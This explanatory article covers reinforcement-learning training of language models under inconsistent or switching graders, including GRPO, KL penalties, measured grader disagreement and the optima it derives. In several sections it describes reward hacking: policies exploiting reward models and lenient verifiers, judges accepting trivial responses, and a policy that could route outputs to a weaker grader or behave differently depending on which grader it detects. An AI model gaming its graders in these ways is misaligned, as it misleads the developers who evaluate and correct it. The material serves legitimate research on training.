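# Training on inconsistent reward signals from switching evaluators

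## What is an inconsistent reward signal, and where does it come from?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model using scores for what it writes. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, and a grader scores them. The grader can be a person, another model or a simple program. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to make models more helpful and safer or better at mathematics and programming.

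The scores together form the reward signal. The signal is inconsistent when the scores don't all follow one standard, so the same output could have earned a different score from another grader, or from the same grader at another time. This usually happens because no single grader can assess everything developers want a model to learn. For example, *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a single stage of training that uses one scoring model for factual questions, another for open-ended ones, a third to check for invented facts in work on long documents, and constraint-checking tools for complicated instructions.

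### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each possible output $y$ for a prompt $x$. At each training step, the policy samples outputs for a batch of prompts, and a grader gives each output a score $r$. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better an output did than some baseline. It then updates the policy's parameters to make high-advantage outputs more likely and low-advantage outputs less likely. The next step samples new outputs from the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, so every update was based on 512 scores.

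The rule behind the update is the policy gradient. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive it from the goal of raising the average score. Leaving out a correction for length, it reads:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average score that the policy earns, and $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which to change the parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. For each sampled output, the formula takes the parameter change that would make that output more likely, multiplies it by the output's score, and averages the results over the outputs. The formula doesn't include which grader produced a score or on what scale, so a mixture of graders can distort training even when the algorithm works as designed.

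Training on raw scores is noisy. If a grader gives every output between 7 and 9, every sampled output gets a strong push upwards, even the bad ones, and only the small differences between the pushes carry information. Subtracting a baseline, a number that is the same for every output to a given prompt, reduces this noise without changing the average update. The probabilities of all outputs must sum to one, so they cannot all rise together, and adding a constant to every score therefore has no effect on average. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

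Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the outputs themselves. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ outputs, and output $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

that is, its score $r_i$ minus the group mean $\bar{r}$, divided by the group's standard deviation $d$ (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the mean). Every word of the output then gets that same advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to predict the baseline, which GRPO saves. The price, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is that the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with its peers. A poor output earns a positive advantage if the rest of its group is worse, and a group in which every output has the same score teaches the policy nothing. Some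 developers leave out the division. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, subtracts the mean only; Wang and colleagues give the reason, which is that dividing by a very small spread inflates the advantages on questions that are far too easy or far too hard.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the model that training started from:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

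The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It becomes very large when the policy favours outputs that the reference model would almost never write, so penalizing it discourages degenerate text that happens to score well. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. DeepSeek set it at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the policy did. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removed the penalty, and Wang and colleagues note that Olmo 3 did too. Such runs have less to restrain the policy when the scores are misleading.

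### Four kinds of grader

Human raters are too slow to score hundreds of outputs at every step, so their judgements mostly reach the policy at second hand. In the procedure that Wang and colleagues trace to OpenAI, people rank between four and nine outputs for a prompt, and developers split each ranking into pairs. The pairs then train a reward model, a network that predicts which output people prefer. It assigns each output a score $r$ such that

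$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores appears in the formula. Adding ten points to every output for a prompt would change none of the predictions, so the scores have no natural zero, and they have no upper or lower limit either.

A judge is a language model prompted to score outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the resulting reward as $\sum_k w_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a common version in which the output passes or fails each criterion and the reward is the weighted fraction passed. Their training judge, GPT-4o mini, was cheap enough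 to score every output at every step. They checked it against a stronger model that cost twenty times as much, which they could afford to run only at intervals. A more accurate grader kept outside the training loop, called a trusted grader, is the usual way to find out what the training grader missed.

The fourth kind, the verifier, decides whether an output is correct. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes training on verifiers as having the same objective as training on a reward model, but with a different scoring function. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 if it does not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, divides verifiers into programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, programs that run the output (such as code against tests), and language models that compare an output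 with a reference. Verifiers and judges overlap, since a language model that answers "yes" or "no" about correctness is a judge used as a verifier.

Developers don't trust either kind of grader for every task. DeepSeek used no reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training, but it needed them for general requests that no rule can check. NVIDIA's team kept mathematics out of the phase that relied on a reward model. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts in that phase had lowered the score on a competition benchmark by 2%. A model meant to handle all these tasks therefore ends up with several graders.

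### How graders differ

Suppose two graders score three answers to the same prompt. P is correct but hedged, Q is correct and plainly worded, and W is confident but wrong. Grader A scores correctness out of 10, while Grader B scores from 1 to 5 and gives higher marks for confidence.

| Answer | Grader A (0–10) | Grader B (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| P: hedged, correct | 8 | 1 |
| Q: plain, correct | 8 | 3 |
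| W: confident, wrong | 3 | 5 |

The most visible difference between A and B is scale. B's top mark is 5, which is only a middling mark from A. Real graders can be further apart. *Nemotron-Cascade* used an unbounded reward model in one phase and a checker that gave only 0 or 1 in another. Even on their own, the unbounded scores made it hard to set a penalty for outputs that mixed languages, because no fixed number was sure to be low enough. *Nemotron-Cascade* therefore gave those outputs the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

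Graders also make mistakes, and the type of mistake matters. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly correct, and not on the prompt or anything else about the output. A checker that flips one verdict in five by chance makes random errors. Its rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting stay constant throughout training, because nothing the policy does changes the chance of a flip.

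A systematic error depends on some feature of the prompt or output. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2". In an audit of mathematics checkers, Gupta and Joshi report that one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Since the pattern is stable, the policy can learn it, and the error rate that developers measured before training may be a poor guide to the rate later on. Learning to write "1/2" is harmless, but an error is dangerous if it is exploitable, meaning that it favours the policy and the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Some judges, for example, will approve a response that consists of a single colon.

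Finally, two graders can each apply their criteria correctly and still disagree because their criteria differ. This is why A and B put W at opposite ends of the ranking. B's preference for confidence is a systematic error if the developer wanted correct answers, but a legitimate criterion if the developer wanted a more assertive style.

NVIDIA's team ran into this kind of conflict when it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a reward model for human preferences. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat quality, rose from 71.7 to 89.9, but its score on IFEval, which checks whether outputs obey precise instructions such as word limits, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. The team attributed the drop mainly to the similarity between its training prompts and the IFEval prompts, and also to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and strict obedience to instructions. These explanations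 are compatible, since conflicting standards do the most damage when the prompts are similar. Early experiments with a rule-based checker as the only grader lowered the model's chat quality instead. Such a checker gives full marks to a badly written summary as long as it stays under 300 words.

A single judge can also be inconsistent. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) trained a model to generate pictures of people wearing chosen clothes and tracked how often one judge marked rubric items as failed. The rate was 11% in the first five steps, 3% when reward peaked around step 40, and 19% by the end. The paper concludes that the judge gave different verdicts on outputs of similar quality. The failure rates alone do not establish this, because the policy's outputs were changing too.

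### Switching schedules

When there are several graders, the switching schedule is the rule that determines which of them scores what. It can assign graders separately for each output. In the hybrid verifier of *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a rule-based check goes first, and a model-based verifier checks only the outputs that the rule marked wrong. This recovered about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rule alone. An output therefore passes if it satisfies either verifier, and outputs in the same group can get their scores from different graders. *AgentOmnia* (2026) similarly uses a judge whenever a rule-based check fails to run.

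More often the grader changes from prompt to prompt. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to treat left-wing and right-wing topics alike, using one of two judging procedures depending on the type of prompt. For one set of about 500 prompts, a judge scored political slant from 1 to 5, with the balanced midpoint, 3, as the best score. For another set of about the same size, a judge scored helpfulness from 0 to 5. The team mixed the two because a policy can look balanced by hedging everything, or helpful by adopting whatever slant the prompt asks for. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise gave each general request either a safety reward or a helpfulness reward, depending on which dataset it came from. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact matching, a mathematics checker, a judge or code execution, depending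 on the dataset. In all these schemes, outputs in the same group are graded by the same standard, but the standard differs between groups.

Switching can also happen at every training step. Yang and colleagues keep the same judge but randomly drop 30–50% of the rubric's criteria from the reward, with a new draw each step. The inconsistency is deliberate, because a policy can less reliably gain reward by exploiting a criterion that is only sometimes scored. They apply the same draw to every output in a group because GRPO computes advantages by comparing scores within the group. If each output were scored on different criteria, the scores wouldn't be comparable and the advantages would mean little.

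The coarsest schedules switch evaluators between phases of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained first with the reward model, then with an instruction checker, and then on mathematics, code and software engineering in turn. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), moved instruction following to the front and human preferences to a later phase, on the view that the best order depends on the model and on which skills interfere with each other. DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the work doesn't improve. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a new criterion every 100 steps and reweights the earlier ones. Evaluators can also change on a calendar schedule. In a 2022 study described by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic collected fresh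 human comparisons and retrained its reward models roughly once a week, so each new round of training used a slightly different grader.

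## How often do graders disagree about the same output?

Measured disagreement between graders ranges from under 1% of outputs, when one automatic evaluator is run twice, to about half, when one mathematics checker is run with two different settings. Part of this range comes from measuring disagreement with different statistics.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders reach the same verdict. It flatters graders that nearly always say yes. Two checkers that each accept 90% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

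$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict. Kappa is 0 for the two random checkers and 1 for perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works for more than two graders. In their basic forms, both count only exact matches, so they don't show whether 8 out of 10 from one grader agrees with 4 out of 5 from another. They also don't measure whether scores vary within a group of outputs. Two pass/fail graders that pass every output in a group agree perfectly, but the policy learns nothing from either because all the outputs get the same score.

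Rank correlation measures how closely two graders agree on the order of outputs. Spearman's rank correlation ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For Graders A and B in the earlier table it is −0.87, because A ties P and Q above W while B puts W first. Only order counts, so the statistic can compare graders that use different scales. GRPO, however, also responds to the distances between scores. Suppose one grader gives three outputs 0, 0.1 and 1, and another gives them 0, 0.9 and 1. Their rank correlation is 1, yet the middle output falls below the group mean under the first grader and above it under the second, so the two graders push the policy in opposite directions on that output. A low correlation can mean that two graders prefer different outputs, or that one of them cannot tell the outputs apart and gives them tied scores.

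### People and reward models

The best-known figures for human raters date from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that the labellers who ranked outputs for OpenAI agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the study where Anthropic retrained its reward models roughly weekly, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons. If either output is equally likely to win, raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so the two figures correspond to kappas of about 0.46 and 0.26.

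This disagreement adds noise to the labels used to train reward models. Reward models also vary with the random seed used in training, which sets things like the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues isolated this effect in an earlier generation of models. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. On summaries, the largest ones predicted an average of 71.4% of held-out human choices, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. This is a demanding test, because several of the 16 may be about equally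 good, and random picks would differ 94% of the time. The result is still relevant to training, which pushes the policy towards the outputs its grader scores highest.

More recently, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. The median variance of their scores for one output was above 3, a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points. Under the preference formula given earlier, a 1.7-point lead means an 85% chance of being preferred. The gap between the preferred and the rejected output also varied across models, so their scores did not differ only by a constant. Some models might still have used a wider scale, which would change the gap but not which output scored higher. All ten shared a frozen base model and differed only in the final layer, which produces the score, so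 fully separate models could disagree more.

A benchmark average can hide variation between training runs of the same reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) retrained a reward model with five seeds, and the model's overall score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark varied by only about 0.011, while its score on one part that depends on subtle differences in preference varied by 0.072.

### Judges

Small language models often disagree when they judge the same outputs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by prompting each of five open-weight models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, in two ways. The judges chose the better output in 1,133 pairs. Kappa and alpha were both 0.20, equivalent to about 60% raw agreement if the two options are equally likely to win.

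Stronger judges disagree less often, but how much less depends on the material. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which matched the reference labels on an average of 92% of 400 pairs from RewardBench and 71% of 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The judges tended to make errors on the same pairs, with error correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 respectively. If two judges have the same error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$ of pairs. This gives roughly 6% for RewardBench and 16% for PKU-SafeRLHF, so on the safety pairs the judges agreed with one another more often (about 84%) than with the labels (71%).

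*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries and had two judges rate the resulting answers from 1 to 10. The judges' scores were about 2.4 points apart on average. The paper describes this as disagreement on about 12% of items, but by its own definition the 12% is the average standard deviation of the two scores for each question, after dividing the scores by 10. With two scores, that is half the gap between them. On this rescaled measure, one judge averaged about 0.85 and the other about 0.64, which alone would give a figure of nearly 11% even if both judges had ranked every answer identically. Most of the 12% may therefore come from one judge scoring higher overall, and the figure doesn't show how often the judges preferred different answers.

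A single evaluator can also give different verdicts on the same output when it is run twice. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict whether Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, would accept a given proof. They ran one of these models on 638 proofs with and without a technique that speeds up text generation. When the model always chose its most probable next word, the two runs agreed on 99.2% of proofs. When each verdict came from a vote among five randomly sampled predictions, they agreed on 94.7%. Both voting runs were 88.6% accurate, so each must have been right about roughly 17 proofs that the other got wrong.

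### Rule-based verifiers

A rule-based verifier usually grades the same output the same way each time, but changing its settings can affect grades more than replacing one judge with another. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems and rewrote them mechanically without changing their meaning, such as by adding a full stop after a fraction. Every rewrite is correct, so when two verifiers disagree about one, exactly one of them is wrong. Two configurations of the math-verify library disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 rewrites. One looks for answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and the other looks for plain expressions.

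Some of this disagreement was predictable, because the plain-expression configuration is not meant to handle 8,313 of the rewrites, including those in set notation. Xin's counts imply that these produced nearly half of the disagreements. On the remaining rewrites, the two configurations still disagreed more than a third of the time. The causes were often trivial, with whitespace and punctuation accounting for 93% of the LaTeX configuration's failures on forms it was supposed to handle. The 49.9% figure is not an estimate of disagreement during training, because models don't produce all these variants equally often.

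Another pair of verifiers in the audit disagreed on 0.4% of the rewrites for which both returned a verdict. One of them returned no verdict for 13% of the rewrites, and a training run would still have to assign those outputs some reward.

Different types of verifier can disagree because one type wrongly rejects correct answers while another wrongly accepts incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi cite tests on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Replacing the rule-based checker with the language-model verifier would therefore change the verdict on about a third of the policy's wrong answers.

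### Disagreement changes as the policy changes

Most of these figures come from fixed collections of outputs, so they miss any change in disagreement during training.

Milikic, Bamas and colleagues measured how often two graders disagreed about the same proof in a system that switched between them from output to output. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write proofs. Lean and a learned evaluator graded each batch at the same time. When the evaluator finished, the system kept the Lean verdicts that had already arrived and used the evaluator's predictions for the rest. With the best evaluator, Lean supplied about 43% of the verdicts. To compare the graders, the team later checked all the outputs from three training steps with Lean, and they repeated this in separate runs with two weaker evaluators.

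| Evaluator | Training step | Agreement with Lean | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage evaluator | 25 | 87.9% | 17.8% |
| | 125 | 81.9% | 25.7% |
| | 250 | 81.7% | 28.9% |
| Single classifier, 8 billion parameters | 25 | 81.1% | 37.0% |
| | 125 | 68.0% | 56.9% |
| | 250 | 59.6% | 74.1% |
| Small classifier, 395 million parameters | 25 | 58.2% | 87.6% |
| | 125 | 29.0% | 99.3% |
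| | 250 | 33.7% | 99.6% |

The evaluators stayed fixed, so the decline came from changes in the policy's outputs. The last column measures this decline better than overall agreement, which also depends on how many of the proofs are valid. By step 125, the small classifier was accepting almost everything, so its 29% agreement mostly reflects the share of valid proofs in the batch. The slight rise in its agreement by step 250 does not mean the classifier got better at recognizing invalid proofs. Milikic and colleagues consider the decline for the weaker evaluators consistent with reward hacking. Each evaluator's figures come from a single run, but the differences between evaluators are large.

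Reward models similarly disagree more as training continues. In the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five outputs per prompt every 2,000 steps and compared how their reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. The models' equal accuracy on the original preference data did little to predict whether they would agree on the outputs that training later produced.

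A more capable policy may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They compared different models, not stages of one training run.

### Do better judgements produce better policies?

If disagreement is partly error, a more accurate judge should help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* by varying how they asked judges for verdicts. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, using either a 3-billion-parameter judge or the larger GPT-OSS-20B to score outputs against a rubric. By default, the judge considered one criterion at a time, wrote an explanation and then answered true or false. The variants used ratings from 0 to 10, moved or removed the explanation,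 or covered all the criteria in one call. Three stronger models provided reference verdicts to measure the judges' accuracy, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also scored the trained policies.

Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Yet that judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings than with true/false verdicts in every setting. The researchers attribute this to ratings separating outputs that true/false verdicts leave tied. They measure ties as the share of output pairs within a group that receive exactly the same reward, averaged over groups. If six of eight outputs score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6%. Under the default protocol, 26–38% of pairs were tied, depending on the policy, judge and subject. Ratings lowered this share in all eight settings.

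The evidence for a gap between accuracy and usefulness is weaker than these counts suggest. Sixteen coin tosses produce at least ten heads 23% of the time, and many of the differences between policies were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The accuracy measures also differ, because a true/false verdict gets full credit or none, while a rating loses a tenth of full credit for each point it is off the reference. The same problem affects repeatability. When Zhang and colleagues asked the judge for each verdict five times, ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but a change from 7 to 8 counts as 90% agreement and a change from true to false counts as none.

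Ties don't fully explain the results either. Judging all criteria in one call raised the tie rate to 64% in the worst case, and judging them one at a time gave the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. But in another setting, removing the judge's explanation raised the tie rate from 35% to 69%, and the policy still scored about the same on held-out medical questions (0.323, compared with 0.321 with the explanation). Asking for the explanation after the verdict produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, so in that case more accurate verdicts mostly coincided with better policies.

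## What is a policy trained towards when graders take turns?

When graders take turns at random and the policy cannot tell which one is scoring, training pushes the policy towards outputs with a high average score. This follows from a few lines of algebra, but many real switching schedules break one of the conditions it depends on.

### The average reward

Suppose that the training system draws grader $k$ with probability $p_k$, whatever the output is, and that grader $k$ gives output $y$ the score $r_k(x,y)$. Chance now enters the policy gradient twice, through the output and through the grader. Its expected value is

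$$\mathbb{E}_{y,k}\big[r_k(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r_{\text{avg}}(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big], \qquad r_{\text{avg}} = \sum_k p_k r_k$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary update for a single grader whose score is the average. This step is valid because the draw doesn't depend on the output, so the weights $p_k$ are the same for every $y$. It also requires that the policy have no information about $k$, so that $\nabla\log\pi$ is the same whichever grader is drawn.

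If Graders A and B from the earlier table take equal turns and their raw scores are used, the average scores are 4.5 for P (hedged, correct), 5.5 for Q (plain, correct) and 4.0 for W (confident, wrong). Training therefore favours Q, which ties for first under A and comes second under B.

In some schedules, the output affects which grader is chosen. The hybrid verifier described earlier, which rechecks only rejected outputs, rewards satisfying either verifier rather than doing well on average. In the proof-writing system of Milikic and colleagues, proofs that take Lean longer to check are more likely to go to the learned evaluator. The target becomes $\sum_k p_k(x,y)\,r_k(x,y)$, where the weights depend on the output, and a policy could in principle gain by writing proofs that are slow to check and that the learned evaluator wrongly accepts.

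### The extra variance

Switching leaves the expected update alone but makes individual updates noisier. Write $s$ for one component of $\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$. The law of total variance splits the variance of an update into a part due to the output and a part due to the grader:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_k s) = \mathrm{Var}_y(r_{\text{avg}}\,s) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[s^2 v(y)\big], \qquad v(y) = \sum_k p_k\,(r_k - r_{\text{avg}})^2$$

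Training directly on the average would produce only the first term. The second term depends on $v(y)$, the variance of the graders' scores for the same output. In the example, $v$ is 12.25 for P, 6.25 for Q and 1 for W. If the policy writes each answer equally often, the mean of $v$ is 6.5 and the variance of the average scores across the three answers is 0.39, so about 94% of the variation in scores comes from the choice of grader.

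More data reduces this noise at a rate that depends on the grader schedule. If each of $N$ outputs gets a freshly drawn grader, averaging divides the extra term by $N$. If one grader scores the whole batch, a larger batch does not reduce the extra term, and the noise averages out only over many training steps.

Part of the noise reflects nothing more than leniency. A's mean score for the three answers is 6.33 and B's is 3, so any answer looks better when A is scoring. A separate baseline for each grader removes this part. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, proved a general result that covers this case: a baseline may depend on a random outside input without biasing the update, provided that the input is independent of the action. For graders, the proof is short. The baseline $b_k$ contributes

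$$\sum_k p_k\, b_k \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x) = \sum_k p_k\, b_k\, \nabla\sum_y \pi(y|x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. If the output influences the draw, the two sums no longer separate and the baseline can bias training.

Subtracting each grader's own mean lowers the average of $v$ from 6.5 to 3.72. The remainder comes from disagreement about which answers are better. For W alone, $v$ rises from 1 to 7.1, because its raw scores of 3 and 5 are close, but 3 is A's lowest score and 5 is B's highest.

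The gain can be large when the outside input dominates the reward. Mao and colleagues trained a policy to send incoming jobs to one of two servers, where a burst of large jobs could make a good choice look bad. A baseline that accounted for the actual arrivals cut the variance of the update by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33%. If a single grader scores all the outputs in a group, GRPO already has a separate baseline for each grader, because the group mean comes from that grader's scores alone. When graders mix within a group, outputs scored by the lenient grader tend to land above the mean and those scored by the strict grader below it.

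### The optimum with a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy for the average reward writes Q every time. With one, the optimum spreads its probability across the answers:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_{\text{avg}}(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact proof. Substituting the formula into the training objective turns it into

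$$J = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well as $\pi^*$. The formula for $\pi^*$ is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that control theorists derived similar results in the 2000s.

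With a starting policy that writes P, Q and W equally often and a KL weight of 1, the optima are:

| Grader | P | Q | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| B only | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| A and B in equal turns | 23.1% | 62.9% | 14.0% |

The derivation in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) implies that the optimum for an average reward is a geometric mean of the optima for the separate rewards, rescaled to sum to one. The bottom row therefore differs from the arithmetic mean of the two rows above it, which would give W 43.5%. Geometric means are sensitive to small values, so A's strong rejection of W counts for more than B's approval.

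The effect of a KL weight of 1 depends on the scale of the scores. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the rewards and the KL weight by the same number leaves the optimum unchanged. But lowering only the weight, from 1 to 0.1, would give Q more than 99.99% of the probability.

GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty also changes the result slightly. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that once training settles, the penalty acts like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Solving the paper's equation for the example, with large groups and no division by the standard deviation, gives about 22%, 62% and 16%.

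### Normalisation

The derivation relies on the update being linear in the score, so that averaging the scores also averages the updates. Subtracting the group mean preserves this linearity. Vojnovic and Yun allow an output's score to be random, which covers drawing a new grader for each output. They find that mean subtraction's only effect on the expected update is to multiply it by $1 - 1/G$ for groups of size $G$.

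Dividing by the standard deviation can change the target. The effect is clearest in groups of two, where the better output always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are. Suppose one grader scores each pair. Q ties with P under A and beats it under B, while W loses to both correct answers under A and beats both under B. Starting from equal probabilities, the average advantage is positive for Q, zero for W and negative for P. W ranks above P despite its lower average score, because A's five-point margin counts no more than B's two-point margin. If the graders switch between outputs instead of between pairs, P and W rank equally. The target can therefore depend on when the graders switch, even if each grader's share of the work stays the same.

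### When the policy can tell who is grading

If the prompt contains a cue about which grader is scoring, such as a phrase that appears only when B is scoring, the policy can condition its behaviour on that cue. The target for each cue is then the average over the graders, weighted by their probabilities given that cue. If the cue always identifies the grader, the example splits into the first two rows of the table, and the policy writes the confident wrong answer 0.3% of the time under A and 87% of the time under B.

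Training rewards this split because, at the KL-weighted optimum, a policy that can condition on its grader averages 6.3 points, compared with 5.1 for one that can't. After training, how the first policy behaves depends on which cue a user's prompt resembles, so an evaluation that includes only A's cue would make it look almost perfectly accurate.

Schedules that assign graders by dataset provide such cues by design. Mathematics questions don't look like chat requests, so a policy can in principle learn each grader's standard where it applies, without averaging them. In practice the two kinds of training still interfere, because they change the same parameters. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with an answer checker and on chat with a reward model. Mixing both in every batch gave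 lower scores than training specialists on one domain. Even when 90% of the prompts were mathematics, the mixed model scored lower on mathematics than the mathematics specialist. The algebra doesn't settle whether policies find subtler cues, so that has to be tested empirically.

### Fast and slow switching

The averaging result describes the expected update at one moment. Over a whole run, the policy follows the average only if the graders switch quickly compared with how fast the policy learns.

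In a toy model, the result depends on how long each grader's turn lasts. The policy that suits grader A is at −1 on a line, the policy that suits grader B is at +1, and each training step closes 1% of the gap to the current grader's target. If the graders alternate at every step, the policy settles near 0, the average of the two targets, and moves only 0.005 to either side. With turns of 100 steps, it swings between about −0.46 and +0.46. With turns of 1,000 steps, it reaches each grader's target almost exactly, so where it ends depends on who graded last.

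*Sign-Error Adaptive Filtering Algorithms for Markovian Parameters* (Hashemi, Yin and Wang, 2012) proves theorems about the same three regimes for adaptive filters, which are programs that update an estimate after each noisy observation. The filter's target jumps at random among several values. When the target jumps much faster than the filter adapts, the filter's path follows the average target. When the speeds are comparable, the path keeps switching direction. When jumps are much rarer, the filter behaves as if the target were constant. These theorems assume that the pull towards the target is roughly proportional to the distance from it, which is not true of a language model. For example, after a long phase under A, the policy would write W 0.3% of the time. Only about one in 19 groups of 16 would contain a W for B to reward, so the policy would be slow to change.

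The KL penalty also affects how much of an earlier phase survives. If A grades until the policy reaches its optimum and B then takes over with the original reference model, the new optimum contains no trace of A, and W gets 87%. Developers often use the latest policy as the new reference instead. The second phase then multiplies the result of the first:

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r_B/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r_A+r_B)/\beta}$$

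Since $r_A + r_B$ is twice the average, this is the optimum for the average reward with half the KL weight: 11% for P, 84% for Q and 4% for W. The order of the phases doesn't matter if each one runs to its optimum.

The results in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) come surprisingly close to this prediction. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same kind of optimum but learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The second stage used the first stage's model as its reference. They measured the margin, or how much more strongly the trained model favoured the preferred output than the original model did. If the formula holds, the margins from training on each objective separately should add up to the margin after both stages.

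| Test pairs | Helpfulness training only | Harmlessness training only | Sum | Both, helpfulness first | Both, harmlessness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| Harmlessness | −0.362 | 0.925 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.707 |

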